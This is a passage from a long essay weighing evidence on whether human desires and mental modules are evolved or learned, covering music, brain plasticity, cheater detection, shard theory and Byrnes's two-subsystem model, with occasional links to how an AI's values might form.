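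Evidence from infants is more favorable to the signalling account. Constance Bainbridge and colleagues (2021) played songs from other societies, in unfamiliar languages, to American babies, whose heart rates fell more during lullabies than during other songs. Pinker could reply that lullabies soothe for the same reasons a soft voice does.

A study of Prader-Willi syndrome is harder for him to explain. In 2017 Samuel Mehr and colleagues reasoned that a baby's genes from its father favour demanding more of the mother than her own genes favour giving, because her other children may not be his. People with Prader-Willi syndrome lack working copies of certain genes that normally come from the father. If song evolved to satisfy a baby's demand for attention, they should need less song to calm them. The researchers tested 39 people with the syndrome and found that music lowered their heart rates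 more than it lowered other people's. Critics of evolutionary psychology ask for this kind of prediction, since researchers would have had little reason to look for the effect without the theory. But the sample is small, and the syndrome also affects appetite, mood and learning.

Brain scans have not settled whether music is an adaptation or a by-product. Researchers have found areas of the auditory cortex that respond more to music than to speech or other sounds, which looks like the special machinery that Pinker's account rules out. But literate adults also have an area that responds especially to written words, and reading cannot be an adaptation. The music areas may likewise develop through learning, over a lifetime of listening.

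A large ethnographic survey in 2019 found music in all 315 societies it examined, which suggested that the main forms of music develop wherever people live. Manvir Singh and Kim Hill (2025) reported an exception among the Northern Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay. Anthropologists who had lived with them for years had seen adults sing alone but never dance or sing to babies. Parents calmed babies with playful talk and funny faces. Singh and Hill think the Aché lost both customs when their population shrank. If so, lullabies and dancing depend on each generation teaching the next, and are less dependable than smiling. This is evidence against any account in which parents sing to babies by instinct, but weaker evidence against the account of Savage and colleagues, who already give culture a large part.

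The twin study that comes closest to measuring the desire for music was published in 2025 by Giacomo Bignardi and colleagues. They found that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in how much Swedish twins enjoy music, and that most of this genetic influence was separate from musical ability and from enjoyment of rewards in general. So the love of music is not just a general capacity for pleasure. But differences between people can't show why people in general enjoy music, and those differences could come from mutations that selection neither favored nor removed.

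None of this is enough to choose between the accounts. The case for adaptation is strongest for songs to infants, which have a plausible use and draw a distinctive response. It is much weaker for listening alone to a recording of Bach, which neither calms a baby nor impresses a rival group. Even if both accounts from 2021 are partly right, much of the music people love is still closer to a by-product than to an adaptation.

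### What is left of the correlates claim

The claim is well supported for the desires that humans share with other primates. Sugar, sex and children each have an obvious link to reproduction, and comparison with related species provides the match that Smith demands. Gould and Lewontin's criticism has little force here, because it takes no ingenious story to explain why an animal that lives on fruit likes sweet things.

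Elsewhere the claim needs to be weaker. Every human desire may draw on something that selection once favoured, but the desire itself need not have benefited anyone's ancestors. Pinker's cheesecake eater still acts on tastes that used to aid reproduction. A person who loves string quartets may be acting on several evolved responses in a combination that no ancestor ever met. Someone who knew everything that helped people reproduce in the Pleistocene could have predicted a taste for sweet food, but probably not a love of string quartets. This does not affect the existence claim, but it makes the goals of any agent shaped in this way, perhaps including an AI, harder to foresee than one would expect from Yudkowsky's list.

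## Brain plasticity and the case against inborn modules

Some psychologists and philosophers think that people acquire many of the abilities Tooby and Cosmides attribute to evolved mechanisms in much the same way that they learn to read. They accept that an adult's brain contains specialized circuits, such as those for faces or speech, but think that activity and experience build these circuits as a child grows, and that genes don't specify them.

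The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued for this view in *Beyond Modularity* (1992). On her account, infants begin with a few biases that draw their attention to certain things, and specialized systems form gradually with use. At first, newborns like looking at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth as much as they like looking at a real face. This crude preference is enough to make them look at many faces, and the skill of telling faces apart comes later.

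Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, had seemed to support inborn modules. Adults with the syndrome talk much better than they handle numbers, as if they had been born with a working language module and a faulty number module. But when Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested very young children with the syndrome in 1999, the children did well at noticing how many objects they saw and poorly at understanding words. So the strengths and weaknesses of an adult mind are an unreliable guide to how it was organized at birth.

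### How activity shapes a brain

Buller and Hardcastle (2000), in *Evolutionary Psychology, Meet Developmental Neurobiology*, explain how growth can produce specialized circuits without a genetic plan for each one. A developing brain makes far more connections than it will keep. In an embryo, several motor neurons connect to the same muscle fibre, then compete, and the weaker ones withdraw until one neuron controls each fibre. Vision depends on similar competition. If a young animal has one eye closed while its visual system is forming, the eye stays healthy but the animal can't see with it, because the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) no longer responds properly to that eye's signals.

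The philosophers Buller and Hardcastle conclude that selection gave people plasticity itself, the capacity to build circuits that suit the demands they meet. People in different places end up with similar circuits because they meet similar demands. Buller and Hardcastle compare the brain to the immune system, which can make an antibody against almost any germ without having a gene for each antibody.

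This is a good comparison, but it also supports the other side. An antibody-making cell multiplies when its antibody binds to a germ, so the immune system has a built-in signal of success. A brain that adapts to its surroundings needs some such signal too. People also inherit receptors for features that many bacteria share, so the immune system combines a general learner with fixed detectors for old and recurrent threats.

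Buller and Hardcastle's argument from the number of genes is weaker. Using the estimate of the time, about 80,000, they pointed out that even if half of these were involved in the brain, they could not specify its trillions of connections. The estimate has since fallen to about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which widens the gap between the number of genes and the number of connections. But genes can build a circuit without specifying each connection, just as they can produce a head of hair without a gene for every hair. A few rules about which kinds of cell connect to which might be enough.

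Brain activity doesn't always come from experience. Buller and Hardcastle report that a relay station for vision deep in the brain doesn't form its normal layers if researchers block the retina's spontaneous signals. In many mammals these signals begin before the eyes have anything to see. The embryo generates this activity itself, and the activity can be as reliable as anything else in its development.

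Lickliter and Honeycutt, in *Developmental Dynamics* (2003), make a more sweeping objection. They reject the idea that the genes contain a program for a trait, which the environment merely triggers, and call it "the phylogeny fallacy". One of their examples is the fibular crest, a piece of bone that connects two bones in a bird's leg. If researchers prevent a chick embryo from moving inside its egg, the crest doesn't form, so no one could have predicted it from the genes alone.

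However, every healthy chick moves in its egg and so grows the crest, which does a useful job. Selection could have favoured genes that make growing tissue respond to movement in this way. A trait can therefore depend on activity and still be an adaptation. Evidence that experience builds a circuit shows how the circuit develops, but not whether selection shaped that process to produce it.

### Rewired ferrets

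Striking evidence for plasticity comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ferrets are born early in development, while the nerve fibres from their eyes are still growing towards their targets. In 1988 Sur, Garraghty and Roe reported removing the usual targets of these fibres in newborn ferrets and cutting off the signals from the ears to the thalamus, a relay station below the cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound, which then passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

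Cells in the auditory cortex of these animals responded to light. In 2000 Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found that the cells were also arranged much like those in the visual cortex, with neighbouring groups responding to edges at different angles. The arrangement was less orderly than in a normal visual cortex.

In the same year von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested how the animals experienced the signals. They used ferrets with the altered wiring in only one half of the brain, and trained them to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light. During training, the light appeared where only the normal half of the brain could detect it, and afterwards where only the rewired pathway could. The ferrets still went to the spout for lights, though they should have gone to the spout for sounds if the auditory cortex turned every signal into something like hearing. They could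 also distinguish patterns of stripes with the rewired pathway, though not stripes as fine as normal ferrets can see.

These experiments show that the input to a region of cortex largely determines what it does, which is strong evidence against the idea that genes fix each region's job in advance. But the surgeons had to operate at birth, and they replaced one well-organized sense with another. All areas of the cortex also have a similar layered structure, which may suit them to many kinds of input. These findings fall well short of showing that a cortex could develop any specialized ability its owner happened to need.

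The development of the normal visual cortex also complicates the case against inborn modules. In 1998 Crair, Gillespie and Stryker found that kittens whose eyelids they had kept shut initially formed the same kind of cortical map of edge angles as other kittens, but needed to see in order to keep it. The eyes and their connections are organized enough to start forming this map without sight.

### The part of the brain that learns to read

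When people learn to read, a small area low on the left side of the brain comes to respond strongly to written words. Its location varies little between readers, even between readers of French and Chinese. People who lose this area to a stroke can often still speak and write, but they read slowly, letter by letter.

Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues (2010) scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Some had never learned to read, some had learned as adults, and others had learned at school as children. The better someone read, the more strongly the visual word form area responded to words, and it also responded in people who had learned as adults. People weren't randomly assigned to learn to read, and those who had been to school differ in other ways. But the late learners had missed school as children, so schooling is less likely to explain the whole result.

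Reading settles in the same place in the brain in nearly everyone. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain this by neuronal recycling, in which a new skill takes over cortex that already does something similar, in this case recognizing the shapes of objects. Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections between this part of the brain and other regions at five predicted where the reading area would be at eight. Evolution did not produce a reading area, but it made some places better suited to become one than others.

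The evidence on faces is more divided. Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues (2017) raised three macaque monkeys without letting them see a face, so their keepers wore masks. The monkeys developed brain areas specialized for hands, but not the areas for faces that other macaques have. Yoichi Sugita found in 2008 that monkeys raised in a similar way still preferred to look at faces. Experience seems necessary for the specialized areas to develop, but researchers still disagree about whether the interest in faces also depends on experience.

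Brain scans of adults are poor evidence for evolved modules, because a brain area can specialize in a task that our ancestors never performed. Such an area can still be in the same place in everyone, and damage to it can cause a specific loss.

### Buller's three targets

In his book *Adapting Minds* (2005), Buller makes the developmental argument part of a general critique. He attacks the claims that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of inborn modules, that these modules suit the life of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers, and that together they make up a universal human nature.

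Buller takes issue with a remark by Cosmides and Tooby that a woman who chose a mate by the same taste she used for food would choose a very strange mate. He imagines a girl who learns by imitation. She learns to pick plump, juicy peaches by watching her parents, but she doesn't look for a plump, juicy husband, because she has learned how to choose men by watching other women. Imitation, a single general mechanism, has given her different standards for different problems.

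The example is a good answer to the claim that different problems always need different mechanisms. It explains the girl's standards better than her desires, though. Imitation could teach her what a good husband is like, but she also has to want a husband and care more about some people's example than others'.

Buller argues against the idea of a "Stone Age mind" by pointing out that modifying an old mechanism takes much less time than building a new one. Researchers moved guppies from streams with many predators to streams with few. After 18 generations, their descendants matured later and at a larger size, and had fewer but bigger offspring. Humans have had about 400 generations since the Pleistocene, and farming and cities changed what it took to raise children. Buller is probably right that human psychology has evolved in that time. But the guppies changed by degree, in size and timing,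 and Tooby and Cosmides already allow for changes of that kind.

Buller also thinks evolutionary psychologists date the mind's origins too late. In Scientific American's *Evolution of the Mind*, he argues that many of our motives are much older than the Pleistocene, and that lust and the attachment between couples probably evolved separately, for different reasons. People are therefore torn between promiscuity and loyalty, and have no single mating strategy that weighs one against the other. This supports the godshatter picture more than it damages it, since Yudkowsky also describes desires that accumulated piecemeal and don't form a plan.

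Buller's case against a universal nature relies on animals such as the marine crustacean *Paracerceis sculpta*. Large males guard groups of females inside sponges, small males sneak past them, and medium-sized males get in by imitating females. The three types differ genetically and have equal reproductive success. Buller adds that a single gene on the Y chromosome starts the development of a boy rather than a girl, so one gene can switch between two complex designs. Tooby and Cosmides had conceded that a single gene might do this in humans too. Buller shows that the possibility isn't far-fetched and that researchers can't rule it out by argument, but he doesn't identify any such difference between human minds apart from sex.

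### The dispute over cheater detection

Cosmides and Tooby also support modules with experiments, the best known of which concern cheating. An exchange of favours can evolve only if people can recognize those who take a benefit without giving anything in return. Cosmides proposed in 1989 that the human mind has a specialized mechanism for noticing them. She tested this with the selection task, a puzzle invented by the psychologist Peter Wason.

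In one version, people see four cards showing R, J, 2 and 8, and read a rule that every card with an R on one side has a 2 on the other. They are asked which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The answer is R and 8, because only an R paired with something other than 2 would break the rule. On average, only 4% of people get it right. Most pick the R alone or the R and the 2.

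Now suppose the rule is "If a person is drinking beer, then that person must be over 19", and the cards show someone drinking beer, someone drinking Coke, a 22-year-old and a 16-year-old. In one study, 73% of people correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two puzzles seem to have the same logical form, so Cosmides inferred that people were looking for cheaters rather than applying logic.

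She then tested a case in which looking for cheaters and following logic lead to different answers. Her participants read about an island where married men have tattooed faces and only they may eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac. One group read that a man who eats cassava root must have a facial tattoo, and 75% picked the cards for the man eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. The other group read the reversed rule: "If a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root." The logically correct cards were now different, but 67% still picked the same two men, who were the potential cheaters.

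Buller thinks that a general ability to reason can explain both results. The rule about letters states a fact, while the rule about beer imposes a duty. A duty to be over 19 draws attention at once to anyone who isn't, whether or not an exchange is involved. The reversed rule makes no sense in a story about who may eat cassava, so people probably understood it as the rule the story implied and then reasoned correctly from that.

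The Center for Evolutionary Psychology replies on its page *What about David Buller's book, Adapting Minds?* that Buller ignored 15 years of evidence against this alternative. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) tested it most directly. They used rules about what people are allowed to do and varied the circumstances, which should matter little if any rule about permission makes people look for violations. But participants found violations most often when breaking the rule would benefit the violator, the violator might intend to break it, and cheating was feasible. They did worse when any of these conditions was missing.

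This is good evidence against the idea that all rules about duties have the same effect. It is weaker evidence against the proposal by Dan Sperber and colleagues (1995) that people choose the cards the story makes most relevant. A story about someone with a reason to cheat makes cheaters relevant, so general comprehension skills could produce the same pattern.

*The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2003) cites two further studies. One found the same ability among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The other tested a man with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion, who was much worse at detecting cheaters than at detecting people who had failed to take safety precautions. His results suggest that one kind of reasoning can be impaired without the other, though it is risky to infer much from one patient.

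Neither study shows that the specialization is inborn. People everywhere deal with cheats, and the damaged area may have become specialized through practice, as the reading area does. Studies of adults can't separate these possibilities. Three- and four-year-olds can already pick out a child who is breaking a rule, which leaves less time for learning but doesn't exclude it.

In the symposium *Life After Evolutionary Psychology*, which opens with Downes (2007), the biologist Kevin Laland calls the cheater-detection hypothesis probably false but a great success, because it led to so much research. The godshatter account depends little on this hypothesis. Detecting cheats is a skill that someone could learn entirely from experience while inheriting the anger that makes people want to punish cheats.

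### Development as a product of selection

Tooby and colleagues' general reply to the developmental objection is that its proponents are attacking a view nobody holds. Biologists have known for decades that the environment can switch genes on and off. Many features of the environment also recur in each generation, so selection can shape development to rely on them. Tooby and colleagues add that Lickliter and Honeycutt's approach predicts nothing, since it is consistent with any result a study of development might produce.

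Their best example is a study of voles by Steven Gaulin. In some species, male voles range over much larger areas than females and navigate better. Voles that had spent their whole lives in a cage about 4,000 times smaller than a normal home range navigated as well as their wild-caught parents, and the males' advantage was just as large, so practice doesn't seem to explain it. Plasticity alone would not lead us to expect this result. The study shows that a complex skill can develop with little relevant experience, at least in a rodent, but it doesn't show how many human skills do so.

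*Modularity in cognition* answers a different part of the objection. Buller and Hardcastle argue that modules must be sealed off from one another to some degree, and that the brain's areas exchange too much information for that. Barrett and Kurzban define modules by their function, so they don't require modules to be sealed off. They expect mental mechanisms to be like the liver and the skin, which have little in common except that each has a function. A mechanism might have access to information from all over the brain and yet process only one kind, such as information about how often something happens.

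Griffiths, in *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, similarly distinguishes developmental, functional and mental modules. He argues that a mental module need only be "virtual", meaning that a mind could work as if it had a separate part for some task without a separate piece of brain for it.

Defining modules by function answers the complaint about leaky boundaries, but it doesn't settle how they originated. Barrett and Kurzban's definition requires a history of selection. The reading area is specialized but has no such history, so by their definition it isn't a module, although a scan would not distinguish it from one. Buller and Hardcastle make the related point that selection can act on what a brain does only through genes that affect how the brain grows. Anyone who claims that a mechanism is an adaptation should therefore be able to say what selection changed in development, even if it was only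 a bias in attention.

In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2022), the evolutionary psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argue that the two sides have been describing the mind at different levels. Evolutionary psychologists ask what job each process does. Their critics tend to picture a conscious person who also has a set of automatic devices, and object to the suggestion that there is nothing but devices. This difference explains much of the heat in the dispute, but dropping the word "modularity" wouldn't settle which specialized processes selection favoured and which come from practice.

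### Whether motives are as plastic as skills

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the cortex and skills such as seeing, reading, navigating and reasoning, while the godshatter account is mainly about what people want. Buller treats some wants differently. According to *Buller Does to Evolutionary Psychology What Kitcher Did to Sociobiology* (Holcomb, 2005), Buller's short list of mental adaptations includes plasticity, early biases, certain hormones and brain chemicals, and some sexual and emotional responses that depend on circuits below the cortex.

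In the Scientific American article, Buller cites the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who identified seven emotional systems that are older than our species: fear, rage, lust, seeking, care, panic and play. Panksepp and colleagues found in 1994 that young rats still play at fighting even if their cortex was removed shortly after birth. The motive to play evidently doesn't need the cortex, where plasticity is most dramatic, though the cortex may do a lot to shape how an animal plays.

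In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published an experiment that separates what an animal has learned from what it wants. A metal lever slid into a rat's cage, and then the rat received a squirt into its mouth of water about as salty as the Dead Sea. A different lever came before a squirt of sugar water. The rats soon learned to approach the sugar lever and avoid the salt lever.

The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them short of sodium, a state these animals had never been in. When the levers next appeared, no liquid followed. The rats went straight to the salt lever, jumped on it and gnawed it, although the liquid that followed it had always tasted disgusting to them.

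If the rats had only stored a value for each lever, based on past results, they would have kept avoiding the salt lever until they had tasted salt again and liked it. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates how attractive a cue is by combining what the animal has learned about it with the current state of its body. The rats had learned that the lever meant salt, but they hadn't learned to want salt when short of sodium, so that part of their motivation must be inherited.

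This partly answers Tooby and Cosmides's question about Susan's eggs, at least for rats. The evidence in humans is weaker. In 1940 Lawson Wilkins and Curt Richter described a small boy whose adrenal glands had failed, so that his body constantly lost sodium. He ate salt by the spoonful and died after a hospital put him on an ordinary diet. But he was only one child, and he might have learned that salt made him feel better.

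Few needs have their own appetite. Paul Rozin showed in the 1960s that rats short of the vitamin thiamine have no inborn taste for it. Instead, they start to avoid the food that is making them ill, try other foods and stick with one that helps. Rats evolved a specific appetite for sodium and a general method for finding most other nutrients. So there is no reason to expect a separate mechanism for every problem, even for motives.

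The plasticity of skills doesn't imply that motives are equally plastic. The ferrets' auditory cortex could learn to process visual signals, but no comparable experiment has made an animal indifferent to food or pain by changing what its cortex receives. In another study from Sur's laboratory, Newton and colleagues (2004) routed visual signals into the hearing pathway of mice. Mice normally learn to fear a sound that comes before a shock faster than they learn to fear a light. The rewired mice learned to fear the light faster than normal mice did. The operation changed which signals could easily cause fear, but the fear itself remained.

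The argument is weaker for Yudkowsky's more elaborate examples, such as the desires to discover important truths and to argue persuasively. These desires depend heavily on the cortex and on language, and nobody has found a circuit for them like the one for salt appetite. Experience may build the desires as well as the related skills.

Experience can also determine what very old motives are directed at. Keith Kendrick and colleagues (1998) gave newborn lambs to goats and newborn kids to sheep. When the males grew up, they preferred to mate with females of their foster mother's species, and three years of living only with their own kind barely changed this. Their genes had provided the desire to mate and a way of learning whom to desire, which works well as long as young animals are raised by their own species. The children in the Israeli nurseries learned in much the same way not to desire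 one another.

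## The view that people learn their values from inborn rewards

The lambs and goat kids raised by foster mothers inherited a desire to mate but learned which animals to desire. Several writers on AI think most human desires form in a similar way. In their view, genes supply some inborn rewards and a brain that learns, and people's values grow out of whatever brings them those rewards. If so, Yudkowsky's "shards of desire" are mostly learned, and evolution directly explains only the rewards a person starts with.

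### Cannell's universal learning machine

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) contrasts sharply with the view of Tooby and Cosmides, which he calls evolved modularity and thinks the LessWrong essays adopted from them. In that view, much of the machinery of thought is innate, and learning mostly adjusts it. Cannell holds instead that "all significant mental algorithms are learned". He thinks only the learning machinery, the rewards, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system, are inborn.

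Taste is one of his examples. Babies are born with detectors for the basic tastes and a simple sense of which ones are good. Feedback from digestion and general health then changes that sense over the years, so adults come to enjoy bitter drinks like coffee and beer.

Cannell's evidence includes the rewired ferrets, blind people who navigate by echoes and process them in what would normally be visual cortex, and the success of artificial neural networks that start with little built in. A reader objected that the brain's specialized regions lie in much the same places in everyone, and that many newborn mammals can already do complicated things. Cannell replied that the rewiring evidence was decisive "at least for the cortex". This qualification matters because many of the circuits behind hunger, fear and lust lie below the cortex.

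Cannell also claims that 99.999% of the information in the adult mind comes from culture. Even if that is roughly right, it doesn't measure how much of what people want is cultural. Most of the information an adult has stored is probably about things like words, faces and the layout of streets. The few inborn bits that make sugar pleasant may affect someone's choices more than millions of bits about streets.

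### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. A full wiring list would have to identify the neuron at the far end of each synapse. Identifying one neuron among roughly 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the list would need 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds.

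Cannell made a similar comparison in the discussion under Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022), with figures that gave a ratio of about a million. Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, answered that nobody thinks the genome codes for every synapse, just as nobody thinks it specifies the position of every cell in the liver. Another participant replied that a short program can produce a very long output, which also answers Buller and Hardcastle's point about the number of genes.

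The size of the genome is an even weaker argument against inborn motives. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, guessed in the same discussion that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Ten thousand lines of fifty characters come to about 4 million bits, less than a thousandth of the genome. The genome therefore has plenty of room for the hundreds of functions Tooby and Cosmides expect, even though most of it has nothing to do with the brain.

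### Turner's argument about learned concepts

A more serious difficulty for inborn motives is explaining how genes could connect them to the right thoughts. Alex Turner, in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), compares this to a problem that AI developers face. An AI will probably form a concept of trees during training, but developers who want it to value trees can't predict which parts of the network will hold that concept, so they can't write code in advance that checks whether the AI is thinking about trees.

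Turner assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, so the concept of death forms in different neurons in different people. If so, genes cannot contain instructions for connecting a fear circuit to those neurons. He concludes that no inborn circuit fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death.

The same reasoning applies to thoughts of one's family, a cheating partner, a swindler or someone of higher status. These examples matter for the godshatter account because Yudkowsky includes status among human desires, and Cosmides and Tooby's best-known proposal is a mechanism for noticing cheaters.

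However, genes can use signals that always arrive in the same place. The nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable position, so an inborn circuit could respond to the outline of a cute face and produce a reward. Of the inborn concepts that Tooby and Cosmides list, *snake* is fairly easy to explain this way because snakes have a distinctive shape, but *cheater* and *enemy* are much harder because cheaters and enemies can look like anyone.

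Turner considers the possibility that the concept of a person always forms in the same relative position, where an inborn circuit could find it. He replies that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas, yet still care about other people. This overstates the difference, since in 2011 Lior Reich and colleagues found that people blind from birth read Braille with the same small brain area that sighted people use to read print. Byrnes defends Turner by pointing out that an area contains a huge number of neurons, and a circuit that connects to all of them cannot pick out one concept. He grants that the concept of death might sit in the same place in most people to within a millimetre, but thinks it very unlikely to involve the same neurons.

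One reader replied that the brain had circuits for fear and hunger long before it had a cortex, and that the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off bodily fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this mechanism but wanted evidence that it also works for abstract concepts.

Turner seems too confident. He first gave a 4% chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and lowered it to 3% after reading about research on chicks. Their pecking had looked innate, but it develops from movements they make inside the egg. This shows that a seemingly inborn behaviour can depend on earlier activity, but it is weak evidence about whether inborn circuits can find learned concepts.

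Miller thought Turner's argument would also rule out the evolution of hearts and retinas, because no gene reads off the design of a finished organ either. He cited jumping spiders, which have extra eyes for spotting predators behind them, as animals with a fear of death built into their bodies. Turner answered that evolution had made people afraid when death seems likely, and that he denied only that they have an inborn detector for the *thought* of death. He felt that they agreed on most points, though Miller had warned against using arguments about neural wiring to make strong claims about what evolution can't do. Turner's argument is therefore about how evolved motives work, and it is compatible with people reliably growing up to fear death or love their families.

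### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed later in 2022 that values consist of "shards". The word recalls Yudkowsky's phrase, but they use it for something people learn. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have strengthened and certain contexts activate.

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. Sugar on the tongue of a hungry baby triggers an inborn reward, which strengthens whatever brain activity came just before it, such as reaching for a juice pouch. At first the result is little more than a habit of reaching for any pouch in view. As the baby learns more about the house, the rewards also strengthen earlier thoughts that led to the juice, such as the idea of going to the kitchen. By then the baby has something like a value, which favours plans that lead to juice even when there is none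 in sight.

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) illustrates the theory with friendship. A friend's smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After many such rewards, the person comes to value the friendship.

Shard theory implies that people don't aim at reward as such. Most people do not want a wire in their brain, even when they hear that it would give them intense pleasure. This would be puzzling if people were trying to get as much reward as possible. According to the theory, they judge the idea by the values they already have, and the wire would not help their friends or their work. Drugs fit the theory too, because someone who has never tried a drug usually doesn't crave it, while someone who has taken it often may want little else.

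In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds that the account resembles conditioning, in which animals learn to associate cues and actions with rewards, but that it neglects "top-down" influences on what people value. For example, a woman who gives up meat after reading a book about farming might change what she eats at home, in restaurants and at her parents' table all at once. It is hard to see how separate rewards in each place could have taught her that.

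The simplest version of the theory also has difficulty explaining the rats that craved salt. No past reward had strengthened a habit of approaching the salt lever, so the theory needs to add an inborn rule that makes salt attractive to an animal that lacks it.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes gives inborn motives a larger role. Pope acknowledged that shard theory owes an enormous amount to Byrnes's picture of the brain, but Byrnes objected when Pope and Turner called the inborn reward circuitry "crude". He thinks it is complex, though much less so than what people learn to want.

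Byrnes's *Two subsystems* (revised in 2026), part of a series on AI modelled on the brain, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the amygdala. Its outputs are useless at first and become useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It has specific rules from evolution, such as what to do when the body is cold or hungry, and sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. A squirrel and a human might have similar learning machinery but learn different things, because a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and a human's rewards high status.

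Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a similar account, in which the cortex resembles an untrained neural network and the steering part of the brain follows relatively fixed rules. Studies of cell types fit this division. When Zizhen Yao and colleagues (2023) sorted millions of cells from mouse brains by which genes were active, they found many more types of neuron in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain than in the cortex. That would make sense if the cortex repeats a general design while the older regions contain many specialized circuits, though we can't infer what the circuits do from the variety of cells alone.

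Byrnes also uses his division to explain why the brain processes some sights twice. A mouse runs for cover when a dark shape expands above it, as an attacking bird would. The visual cortex might learn to recognize such shapes, but the genes can't determine in advance which of its neurons will. The mouse therefore has a separate detector in its brainstem, connected directly to the circuit for running away.

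This arrangement works for detecting birds overhead, but people also want things that no inborn detector could recognize. To explain these wants, Byrnes proposes that parts of the Learning Subsystem learn to predict the Steering Subsystem's responses. He explains this elsewhere in the series with the example of wanting cake.

When someone first tastes a new kind of cake, the sugar triggers inborn responses such as reward and a watering mouth. Other circuits, in regions such as the amygdala and the striatum, learn to predict these responses from the cortex's signals about what the person is seeing and thinking. The Steering Subsystem's actual responses correct the predictions. After a few slices, just thinking of the cake makes these circuits predict sweetness. The Steering Subsystem responds to the prediction much as it would to the taste, so the idea of fetching some cake becomes attractive.

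On this account, the predicting circuits learn which neurons represent cake because those neurons were active just before the sugar arrived, so the genes don't have to specify them. The process also explains the salt experiment, which Byrnes discussed in a 2020 essay. The rats' learned prediction of salt fed into an inborn rule that responds to salt according to how much the body needs it.

Byrnes's account is less complete for social motives. He lists love, guilt, jealousy and a sense of fairness among the instincts that depend on the Steering Subsystem. He suggests that certain cues from other people start the process, as sugar does for cake, but he regards the details as an unsolved problem. He thinks such motives don't simply come with intelligence, partly because some sociopaths understand the world well but seem to lack them. This suggests that general learning isn't enough to produce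 guilt, but it doesn't show that guilt has its own circuit.

### A test on siblings

Sexual aversion to siblings is a good test of these ideas, because a preference about one's own family seems to need the kind of concept that Turner thinks genes can't point to. Among both younger siblings and the Israeli nursery companions, the aversion was linked to growing up together rather than to what people knew about kinship.

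We should expect this if Turner is right. An inborn circuit needs only a rule that reduces later sexual interest in whoever was constantly around during childhood, not the concept of a sister. The child's brain learns to recognize each of these people, and the rule can attach to what it has learned, much as the predicting circuits attach to the thought of cake. Such a rule should wrongly reduce attraction between unrelated children who grow up together and fail to reduce it between siblings who grow up apart. An inborn concept of a sibling that drew on everything a person knows would make neither mistake.

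The sign that matters most for older siblings, seeing their own mother care for a newborn, is harder to reduce to a crude cue. A child would have to recognize its mother, notice that she is looking after this particular baby, and keep treating the baby as kin long after it has grown up. A simpler cue, such as having lived with someone since that person was a baby, might be enough. Researchers could test this by studying older children who grew up with a baby that another woman in the household was raising. If the simpler cue is enough, these children should show the same aversion as older siblings do.

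Even using years of living together as a cue requires a fairly specific inborn rule. Siblings can't usually learn their aversion to sex with each other from bad experiences, as shard theory describes, because few have had such experiences. Parents' disapproval doesn't explain the aversion among the nursery companions, since nobody forbade them to marry. The aversion isn't a general effect of familiarity either, since living with someone for years also makes people more willing to help them. The same cue increases helping and reduces sexual desire, as Tooby and Cosmides would expect. The case supports Turner on how genes can shape a child's feelings about particular people, but it fits Byrnes's long list of specific drives better than a few crude rewards.

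### Miller's objection from heritability

Miller objected to shard theory mainly because twin studies show that values are partly heritable. These studies compare identical twins, who have the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' scores on a political questionnaire correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.3. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.4, so genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in scores. The remaining 0.1 of the identical twins' correlation is the estimated effect of growing up in the same family.

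The largest analysis of this kind, by Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015), combined results for 17,804 traits from more than 14 million pairs of twins, many of whom took part in several studies. The average heritability was 49%, and the shared family environment accounted for about 17% of the variation. Miller cites heritabilities of about 40% for political values and for the main personality traits. He also reports that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He thought shard theory implied that genes would instead matter less as experience accumulated.

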